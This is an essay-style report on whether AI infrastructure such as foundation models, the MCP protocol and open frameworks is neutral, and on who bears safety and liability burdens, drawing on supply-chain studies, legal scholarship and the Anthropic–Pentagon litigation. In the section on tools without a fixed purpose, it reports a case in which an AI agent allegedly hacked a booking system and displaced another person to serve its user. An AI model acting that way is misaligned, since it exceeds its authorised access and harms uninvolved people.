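# Neutral AI infrastructure and who ends up responsible for safety

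## What counts as AI infrastructure and what it means to call it neutral

AI infrastructure is the shared layer of models, protocols and software on which companies, public bodies and individuals build AI applications. Most organisations that use AI rent or download a model rather than train one, and connect it to their data with code that somebody else wrote. Makers of this layer often call it neutral, and many add that whoever deploys the finished application is responsible for its safety. Critics reply that this claim shifts the work and cost of safety onto the parties least able to bear them.

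The word "infrastructure" can also cover chips, data centres and training data, but the argument over neutrality mostly concerns software, particularly foundation models, agent protocols and open frameworks.

### Three kinds of infrastructure

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that its maker trains once and others adapt to many uses. Some makers keep the model on their own computers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of them.

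An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for connecting AI agents (systems in which a model takes actions as well as producing text) to tools, data and other agents. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by two of MCP's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier.

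An open framework is a library of free, reusable code for building AI applications. LangChain, a prominent example, reached 72.3 million downloads in a month, VentureBeat reported in 2025. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but they roughly indicate how much other software depends on each product. The layers also come bundled. OpenAI's kit for building agents and LangChain both include MCP as a dependency, according to a conference report by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that houses the protocol. A developer who picks either one also takes on MCP, perhaps without having thought about it.

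### One tool and the parties behind it

Suppose a small clinic buys an ordinary tool that summarises patients' notes. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which a coalition of companies, charities and academics expanded in 2024, maps a chain that runs from hardware suppliers, through a version of Meta's Llama model adapted to medicine, to patients.

A clinician about to see a patient asks the tool for a summary of the past two years. Framework code inside the application adds standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use, then sends everything to the foundation model. The model produces a series of tool calls, which travel over MCP to the records system, the appointments calendar and a folder of hospital letters. One question often sets off several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives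 the example of a request for help with a meeting, which leads to calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. The model turns the results into a page of text, which the clinician reads.

The company that built the application is the integrator. The clinic is the deployer because it puts the tool into use under its own authority. Everyone whose product the integrator built on is an upstream maker. The patient is the affected person because a failure can harm them, whether or not they agreed to the tool's use.

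| Party | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training data, test results, known weaknesses; little about how the clinic uses the text | Training, built-in refusals, documentation |
| MCP maintainers | The specification and the flaws people report in it | What every conforming product must do |
| Framework developers | Their own code and bug reports | Default settings, such as whether a tool call waits for human approval |
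| Integrator | Its instructions, test cases and logs; the model only from outside | Choice of model, instructions, filters, access to records |
| Clinic (deployer) | Its patients, staff and routines; the software only as a product | Whether to buy the tool, who may use it, what checks staff must make |
| Clinician | The summary and, given time, the full notes | Whether to rely on the summary |
| Patient (affected person) | Often nothing | Little beyond refusing, if anyone asks |

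*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), describes much the same chain, but calls the integrator a "deployer" and the clinic a "user". According to the paper, the model's developer knows its limitations and failure modes but not how people will use it. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. The organisation using the tool understands its own purposes best but may know nothing of the weaknesses that others further up the chain have found. Microsoft, itself a large supplier, funded the research. The paper keeps the regulated user primarily responsible, which suits suppliers, but it also argues that regulation should reach suppliers, which may be against their interests.

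Now suppose the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. This could happen even if each part is working as its maker intended. The model may tend to drop items from long inputs. The framework may have cut the record short to make it fit, or the records connector may have returned only recent entries. The integrator's instructions may have asked for "active problems", and the model may not have counted an allergy noted nine years ago as one.

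Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this kind of compounding a cascade. In their hypothetical, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service flags a mental health crisis, a model drafts a therapeutic reply, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. They don't measure how often this happens, but they show that testing the model alone would miss the problem and that releasing its weights would not fix it, since the surrounding code can stay closed.

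Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk: suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts interact. Better disclosure would help with confidentiality, but it can do little about an interaction that nobody has yet observed.

### Who supplies whom

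A real chain is less tidy than the clinic's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to chart it. The researchers started from 36 model providers, ran month-by-month web searches from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 excluding names that appear fewer than three times. A hand check of 50 relationships confirmed 45 in every detail, and four of the other five had sources that nobody could check. Some links are indirect, such as an entry in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

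Cen and colleagues describe resources and control as concentrated at the top of the chain, while use and risk spread rapidly at the bottom. This picture is more a motivation for their study than a finding of it. They searched outward from big model providers, in English, through news stories and press releases, so they acknowledge that their coverage is densest at the top. Small buyers, such as a clinic that buys a summarising tool, do not usually issue press releases. The map is therefore good evidence about the large suppliers, but it offers little about the small buyers, and the neutrality argument depends on them.

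*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the claim about concentration. It documents 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which rely on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). The researchers also looked for public information on safety and found none for 135 of 240 entries. They did no testing themselves, so a blank entry does not prove that a company skipped the work. But whether the work was skipped or just not published hardly matters to a buyer such as a clinic, which cannot take account of a test it has no way of reading about.

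### Four senses of "neutral"

People who call infrastructure neutral may mean that no single company owns it, that it treats all users equally, that it has no values built in, or that its makers bear no responsibility for how others use it. The last is a claim about who should answer for harm, and it does not follow from any of the others.

Infrastructure can be called neutral because of who owns it. When Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects, it said it was committed to keeping the protocol "vendor-neutral". The Linux Foundation's director promised it a "neutral home" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and by October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Neutrality here concerns who steers the protocol, but the project has also taken on safety work. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates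 to Enterprise Infrastructure*, reported that the July 2026 release makes it compulsory to check which login server issued a response, which closes off a class of attacks that rely on confusing one server with another. This shows that a body without a single owner can set a security rule for everyone, though whether the maintainers do enough is sharply disputed.

A telephone company that connects any two callers is neutral in the sense that it treats them equally. Among AI companies, the nearest case is a hosting service such as Hugging Face, from which developers download models. Partnership on AI recommends that hosts take, review and act on reports of violations, and that they interpret model licences consistently. A host that removes every model that breaks a published rule, whoever uploaded it, treats its users equally and also accepts some responsibility for what it distributes. Partnership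 on AI also records a worry that reviewing models before upload might make a host "a publisher rather than a neutral platform". Since a review can apply the same criteria to everyone, that worry makes sense only if "neutral" means "not answerable for content".

Philosophers disagree about whether any technology can be free of values. Even if the clinic's model is, and favours no use or outcome, it still drops allergies from long records. This defect doesn't involve values, but the model's maker could have seen it in testing and shipped the model without a warning. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions people took. They are discussing people who use machines, but the same two questions seem to apply to people who build them.

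A maker who wants to disclaim responsibility for how its infrastructure is used needs an argument beyond calling it neutral. Facts about ownership, access and design may support part of that argument. For instance, a project that nobody owns may have no money to pay staff. That could be a good reason to ask less of it, but the reason would be its lack of money rather than its neutrality.

### What it takes to bear responsibility

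Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only where the responsible party has both knowledge and control at the same time. Those two conditions are necessary, but a party that meets them may still fail to prevent a harm or to make up for it. Being able to bear responsibility takes four capacities:

1. knowing about the risk, or being in a position to find out;
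2. being able to change the part of the system that produces it;
3. having the staff and money to do so, and to keep doing so;
4. being able to pay for the harm if prevention fails.

The first thing to know about a product is what is in it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) offers a simple taxonomy that organisations without AI expertise can use to list what their systems depend on, though its effectiveness is still untested. Even with a complete list, the clinic would know which model it relies on but not what that model gets wrong.

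Who can best reduce a risk depends on the risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a model's maker can limit the reproduction of sensitive training data more reliably than many downstream developers can with overlapping safeguards. The paper adds that some risks appear only once an agent has particular tools in a particular setting, where the model's maker cannot fully anticipate them. Registering a system's owner does not change who can reduce these risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for registering AI systems, holds that recording a downstream company as the owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

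Handling safety also takes staff and money. Partnership on AI describes adversarial testing before release as resource-intensive, and a two-person integrator may know what to test but have nobody to do it. Volunteers who maintain a framework may know the code better than anyone and be able to fix it quickly, yet have no funds to compensate a harmed patient. A hospital group with good insurance can pay for harm but can't change the model. Large model makers usually have the staff and the money, but only part of the knowledge. One party seldom has the knowledge, the ability to change the system, the staff and the money all at once, which is why a general question about who is "best placed" to handle safety tends to get a vague answer.

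### What can be shifted

Talk of shifting burdens also conflates the work of prevention, legal liability, and the loss itself. In the clinic, a condition of sale that requires staff to check every summary against the full notes shifts the work of prevention to them. A supplier that disclaims damages in the contract tries to shift liability, and how far it succeeds depends on the contract and on how statutes define providers and deployers. The loss falls first on the patient who has the allergic reaction. Compensation can later shift the financial part of that loss to someone else, but the patient still bears the injury.

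These can fall on different parties. A court might hold the integrator liable, but if the integrator has no assets (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof), the patient still bears the loss. Work assigned to someone who lacks the capacity to do it may not get done at all. A clinician with ten minutes per patient will not reread two years of notes to verify a summary that was meant to save that reading. *Regulating AI Agents* observes, drawing on earlier research, that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and that this can undermine risk management when the party responsible for it lacks practical control.

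Some argue that integrators and deployers should be responsible for safety, because only they know a setting well enough to judge what is safe in it. Others argue that the upstream maker should be responsible, because it has the knowledge, access and money to prevent a harm once for everyone who builds on its product. A third group would divide the duties, so that each party is responsible for the risks it can see and change.

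## The case for neutral infrastructure with safety decided at the point of use

People who would leave safety to integrators and deployers argue that an upstream maker is poorly placed to prevent harm from AI, and that forcing the maker to try does damage of its own. They do not usually deny that AI causes harm. Their position resembles the end-to-end argument, which says that a network should leave a function to its endpoints when only they can carry it out completely. Defenders of this position give four main reasons, and a reader can accept one without the rest.

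### What the model cannot know

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or file. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that the email itself is ordinary prose, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the person requesting the email doesn't need to show the model. However well trained it is, the model lacks the fact that would settle whether it should help. Its maker can have it write all such emails or refuse them all, but refusing would also block a lot of honest marketing.

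The two computer scientists find the same pattern in disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add a misleading frame afterwards. Research they cite found that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material, so even a model that never wrote a falsehood would still be useful to propagandists. They conclude that "defenses against misuse must primarily be located outside models", where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

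Narayanan and Kapoor restrict this argument mostly to misuse. They think it is weaker for accidents, and they say studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on flawed models for legal or medical advice. The clinic's lost penicillin allergy is closer to those cases, since nobody misused the summariser.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some output is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Mass-casualty weapons are a harder case, which they treat much like phishing. They argue that most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask is general biology, that the information is already online, and that the difficult part is the laboratory work. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it gave no help.

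But a maker can set one sensible policy for all users without knowing who they are or being sure of their purposes. Let *p* be the share of requests of some type that come from people who mean harm, *H* the extra harm from answering one of those requests, and *B* the benefit of answering an honest one. Refusing every request of that type is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If one request in a million is malicious, refusal is worthwhile only if *H* is at least about a million times *B*. Helping to write a phishing email will seldom do that much harm relative to *B*. Supplying a missing step in making a transmissible pathogen could, even if very few of the people who wanted it could complete the other steps.

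Narayanan and Kapoor accepted reasoning of this kind when they corrected their essay. They had exempted sexual images made without consent from their rule, but withdrew the exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify. The size of *H*, which counts only harm that the person could not have done without the model, is still in dispute. Their doubts about it concerned the models of early 2024, so the question has to be asked again for each stronger model.

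Narayanan and Kapoor still ask a good deal of developers. They say anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, which is easier to detect across hundreds of an account's queries than in a single one. Outsiders should lead adversarial testing, since developers have a reason not to look for dangers they cannot fix. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that defences at the point of use impose "a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers, who profit from the good uses, should morally bear part of it, but they know of no legal way to make them do so.

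### Tools without a fixed purpose

The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard opposes requiring developers to guarantee that their models are safe. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee people will never use such a device to do harm. If the law required a guarantee, he argues, developers could comply only by keeping the model on their own machines and offering the public a narrow, supervised service. They could not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could retrain the model for any purpose.

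Howard would "regulate usage, not development". The state would set rules for high-risk applications such as medicine, hold those most responsible directly liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. In 2024 he extended the argument to liability, warning that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, the only ones left would be "big businesses with well funded legal teams" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The legal scholar Kevin Frazier also raised the concern about small firms in 2025, when he defended a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules, arguing in part that a patchwork of liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium risked replacing emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

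The fact that a maker cannot guarantee safety does not mean it should have no liability. A carmaker cannot guarantee that no driver will run somebody over, but it is still liable for faulty brakes. Howard himself writes that toolmakers generally escape blame "unless they were negligent" or directly contributed to the harm. If negligence matters, the dispute is about what a careful maker would do. His worry about cost still applies to small publishers, because even a careful one may have to pay lawyers to prove that it was careful. It applies much less to a company that already has a legal department.

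Regulating use also depends on the law being able to reach the user. Someone who commits fraud with a downloaded model may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. And no court award can make up for mass deaths. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own for governing the most advanced models, and "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check beforehand that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

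Even a user who is easy to find may have done nothing wrong. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class. Howard's 2023 argument that models only calculate numbers and do no harm until somebody uses them still holds for weights on a disk, but an agent also selects the steps between a request and its result. That selection depends on the maker's training as well as on the tools and permissions that the integrator supplied. Under a rule that considered only what the user asked for, nobody would be at fault here.

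Legislators have begun to respond to such cases. A bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Some opponents of regulation have also changed their position. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) describes a growing trend on the "technolibertarian right" of accepting that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and then using this to argue against regulation. People who argue this way share Howard's opposition to rules on development but not his opposition to liability for toolmakers. Marcus supports liability but thinks it is pointless without suitable regulation.

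### Who knows the rules

A securities firm that uses a general-purpose AI model probably knows more securities law than the model's vendor. Solowey (2024) based his argument on this in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, an essay that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also published. He opposed a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

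Solowey asks which party is the "least-cost avoider", the economists' term for whoever could prevent a violation most cheaply. A broker already employs a compliance team and knows what business it plans to do, whereas the vendor would have to build a compliance programme covering every violation that any customer might commit. Even a private investor with no legal training, he argues, can usually buy advice about one known activity for less than that programme would cost the vendor. He adds that regulators and private plaintiffs would prefer to pursue the vendor because it is prominent and seems able to pay, so vendors would regularly pay for their customers' offences. He grants that having a single, clearly liable party would save the legal system some administrative costs.

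People who know the rules for a use may not know how the tool fails, though. A broker can tell that a false earnings figure in a client letter is a legal problem, but may not know how often the model invents figures. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from February 2025, raises the case of a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks a model. If the attack costs an outsider money, a user with "little or no technical expertise" could not have foreseen it, and a compliance team might not have either.

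Solowey's argument therefore works best for a regulated firm facing a legal risk it already understands. He notes that in most of the United States a maker's liability for faulty products covers physical injury but not purely economic loss, which is a reason not to hold vendors liable in securities cases. That reason does not carry over to the clinic, where a patient who has an allergic reaction is physically injured.

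Cato's writers still favor light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) urged legislators in November to address "core concerns" without sacrificing innovation.

### Who sets the limits

Howard's deepest worry about safety rules aimed at developers is that they could leave a few companies with the full models and everyone else with a restricted service, so that those companies decide what everyone else may do. A firm whose model people use for most of their reading and writing can, he says, "shape what people believe, how people act" and censor whatever it chooses. Its lead also compounds, because developers can use a strong model to build the next one. Licensing would make it harder for rivals to catch up, and incumbents would have a strong incentive to capture the licensing board. He thinks safety would suffer too, since fewer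 outsiders could look for flaws and the whole system would have a single point of failure.

However, AI companies would still have power if they stopped limiting how their models are used. The makers of the three model families on which most prominent agents rely would still choose the training data, set the prices and decide who gets an account. Publishing the weights, as Howard prefers, would disperse some of that power, but it would also give more people the means to cause harm, and the maker would lose most of its control over the model. Having a legislature set the limits instead of a company would address the complaint that unaccountable executives govern everyone, but not the fear that those executives would capture the regulator.

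Who gains when a vendor gives up its limits depends on who the customer is, and in 2026 the customer was the US military.

### The Pentagon's demand for a model without vendor limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed history. The military's terms of use were looser than the public's, allowing offensive cyber operations for example, but they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on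 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" it. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the military call them in real time to request an exception. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. The department also denied wanting to do what the clauses forbade. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, the clauses would have restricted the department little, and the dispute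 was over who had the right to write them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for the limits. The first was technical. He said they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This responds directly to the argument from expertise, since the Pentagon knows more about war than any vendor but may know less about how Claude fails. The second was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law was not enough. Here a private company was deciding what a government may do, which is close to what Howard feared. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

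On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. Formal designations under two statutes followed.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The court said the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not punish Anthropic. It also found that the usage limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The limits therefore depended on the military keeping to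 the contract, even though Anthropic had set them.

The Pentagon was also far better equipped than most deployers to take charge of safety. It and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, whereas the clinic has to trust its summariser without testing it. But the Americans whom a surveillance programme might have covered were not parties to the contract, and a deployer's ability to protect its own interests does not protect them.

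On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no remote switch. The judges answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. They also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. They had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand.

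The majority's point about training is a problem for anyone hoping to buy a neutral model. Deleting the two clauses would have removed the vendor's limits from the Pentagon's contract, but the vendor's choices would still have been in the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits any supplier's large model, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's was no riskier than the others.

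Several groups that favour light regulation took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from Cato, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others. This is compatible with Solowey's essay, because a person can oppose requiring vendors to police their customers and still defend a vendor's freedom to set its own terms.

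Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deliberate subversion, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, a powerful enough customer can impose neutrality on suppliers that would rather keep some limits. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, similarly arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the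 executive in three major cases since 2018.

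## The case that calling infrastructure neutral moves burdens onto weaker parties

The Pentagon could test a model itself and insist that the supplier drop its limits. A clinic or a two-person integrator usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and if those terms make the customer responsible for safety, the customer must find the time and money for it. Critics argue that calling infrastructure neutral helps makers justify such terms. They have a good philosophical argument that neutrality cannot excuse a maker, but their evidence about what happens in real supply chains is weaker.

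### The argument from neutrality

Makers seldom write the argument out in full, but it has three steps:

1. The artefact (the model, protocol or framework) holds no values.
2. So its maker makes no moral choice in producing it.
3. So keeping it safe is the task of whoever uses it.

According to the philosophy paper *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, people who consider artefacts neutral usually conclude that nobody should stop the creation of new ones, because the blame for what follows belongs to the people who use them. The paper rejects the claim that artefacts are neutral.

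The political theorist Langdon Winner made the classic attack on the first step in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He argued that the planner Robert Moses had made the overpasses above the Long Island parkways near New York too low for buses, which kept Black residents who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute this account of Moses's motives. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, replies that the dispute matters less than it seems, because the neutrality thesis is that artefacts *cannot* hold values, so even one possible bridge of this kind would refute it. As Winner recognised, his example shows only that particular bridges can have a political purpose, not that bridges in general do. Similarly, a chatbot that favours some outcome does not show that every foundation model does.

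The philosopher Joseph Pitt wrote the fullest defence of neutrality, *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). He argued that if artefacts held values in any meaningful sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts. A blueprint of Moses's overpass gives its height and the depth of its roadbed as numbers, and Pitt saw no principled reason to call one number a value and the other a measurement. He accepted that engineers weigh cost against safety, but thought that anyone who makes a decision does the same. On his view, calling a bridge value-laden therefore means only that people made decisions about it. He also worried that people would blame machines for their own acts.

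In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller (2021) answers that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. The low overpasses worked partly because their purpose was hard to notice, whereas an open ban would probably have met opposition. People can still uncover such values by asking why a feature exists. The bars that divide a city bench into seats, for example, stop homeless people from sleeping on it. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if a value-laden function requires some of its features and nothing else reasonably justifies them. He also argues that the point matters because artefacts outlast the decisions behind them. The builders of New York's subway could have made it accessible to disabled people, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it.

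Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but finds his replies to Pitt unconvincing. Heyndels thinks Pitt is wrong to treat artefacts as mere physical objects, because people make them to do a job. Historians can establish from records what job a designer intended, and social scientists can measure harmful effects that nobody intended.

Unintended effects matter most for software defaults. In Miller's example from colour photography, laboratories calibrated their prints against a standard card showing a white woman. A technician adjusted the colours until her skin looked right, then used the same settings for customers' photographs. The technician did not have to think about race, but customers with darker skin often received portraits in the wrong shades and had no access to the settings.

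The card does not meet Miller's own test, because a laboratory needs some reference image, which is another good reason to use one. Most software defaults would not meet it either, for the same kind of reason. Heyndels's approach works better for them because it covers a design's effects as well as the reasons for it.

Suppose the framework behind the clinic's summariser has to shorten long records, and by default it drops the oldest entries. The default is reasonable, because recent entries usually matter more and shorter inputs cost less to process, but it favours patients whose important facts are recent over the patient whose penicillin allergy was noted nine years ago. Any other rule for shortening the record would also favour some patients over others. The patient can't change the default, although an integrator who knows about it can.

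Some components may still be neutral. For example, a protocol's rule for numbering messages does not seem to favour anyone. Even for such components, the other two steps of the argument fail.

### What a maker owes over a neutral object

A rope maker decides how strong the rope should be, how to test it and what to print on the label. Each decision can be careful or careless, whether or not rope holds values. Miller imagines a defender of neutrality who says that engineers should refuse to build death camps because they can expect people to use the neutral buildings for evil. He thinks this reason is too weak for such a case. But it is a moral reason, and it applies to the builder rather than the user. The second step therefore fails even if the first is true.

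Hilbert (2026) points out in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that someone has to specify what a machine learning system should optimise before it can learn anything. He cites an American algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need, and the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same scores. A hospital that bought the scores was also relying on the designers' decision to measure need by cost.

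But a deliberate choice is not always blameworthy. A developer who trains a model to predict the next word has chosen an objective, but may have had little ability to foresee how a particular customer would use the model. Hilbert would base each party's degree of responsibility on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He acknowledges that the law still lacks a good way to divide responsibility when many parties build one system.

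Product law shows why the third step fails. According to Hilbert's brief history, American courts held manufacturers responsible for a defective car wheel in 1916 and an exploding Coca-Cola bottle in 1944. The bottle ruling didn't require proof that bottles in general tend to explode. In the 1916 case, the carmaker Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court still expected Buick to inspect it. Buick's position was closest to that of an integrator. The ruling is therefore a precedent against leaving all responsibility with the driver, but it doesn't settle what duty the wheel's maker had.

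Even a company that only carries other people's messages can have duties. Lingo Telecom did not write the script or choose the voice for AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that the US telecoms regulator still fined the company $1 million for transmitting the calls.

None of this excuses users, though Pitt was concerned that such arguments would. Two people can both be to blame for one injury, even if a court divides the damages between them. The maker also need not do all the safety work. If a framework's default favours some patients over others, the integrator may still be the party that can correct it most easily.

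### How the burden is said to move

The word a company uses for itself can affect what others expect of it. In *The Politics of 'Platforms'* (2010), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie examined how YouTube and similar companies used the word "platform", which can mean a base for running software, a stage to speak from or a political position. YouTube could offer users a place to be heard and advertisers an audience, while presenting itself to lawmakers as a host for what other people said. "Infrastructure" has a similar appeal, because it suggests passive support for other people's activity. However, Gillespie's analysis of how companies talked cannot measure how far that talk changed what lawmakers did.

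Contracts have more direct effects. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes AI services that run on the provider's computers and that customers use over the internet. Smaller customers generally get a standard contract they can't negotiate, in which the provider reserves the right to change or withdraw the service at will and disclaims responsibility for the results of its use. Under European data protection law, providers typically claim to be only "processors", which act on a customer's instructions and have limited duties, even when they use the customer's data to improve their own products. A provider may depend very little on a customer that needs the service to stay in business.

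Cobbe and colleagues also introduce the "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but often nothing further. The clinic might know the integrator and the name of the model, but not who labelled the training data. Providers also see only part of the chain, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows or controls enough of both production and use to assess the risks reliably.

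This complicates the critics' case, because a model maker that says it cannot foresee how a clinic will use its product may be telling the truth. But a large provider can do more about its ignorance than a small customer can. It can ask customers about their plans, monitor for misuse and write the contract. A small customer can do little more than choose another provider, probably on similar terms. Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and legal analysis. They did not count how many contracts contain such terms or trace any injuries to those terms.

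*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) is the best evidence of how engineers think about these divisions. It draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Some worked at small start-ups and others at multinationals with more than 100,000 staff. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, personal contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals.

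The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always said preventing it was somebody else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another engineer, who built translation demonstrations from existing parts, said that he was not fully responsible for the framework beneath them because it was open source, and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He seemed to Widder and Nafus to be stating what he believed was a fact rather than making an excuse.

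Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat anything outside their part as someone else's concern. Growth strengthens this habit. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company said his colleagues had met most of their customers in person, but that this "doesn't scale".

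Some of the leftover work went to people with less standing in the same company. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits. Another contractor, who joined a team temporarily, complained that he had to finish ethics tasks it had left undone. These interviews are direct evidence that safety-related work moved to weaker parties, although those parties were inside the companies rather than further down the supply chain.

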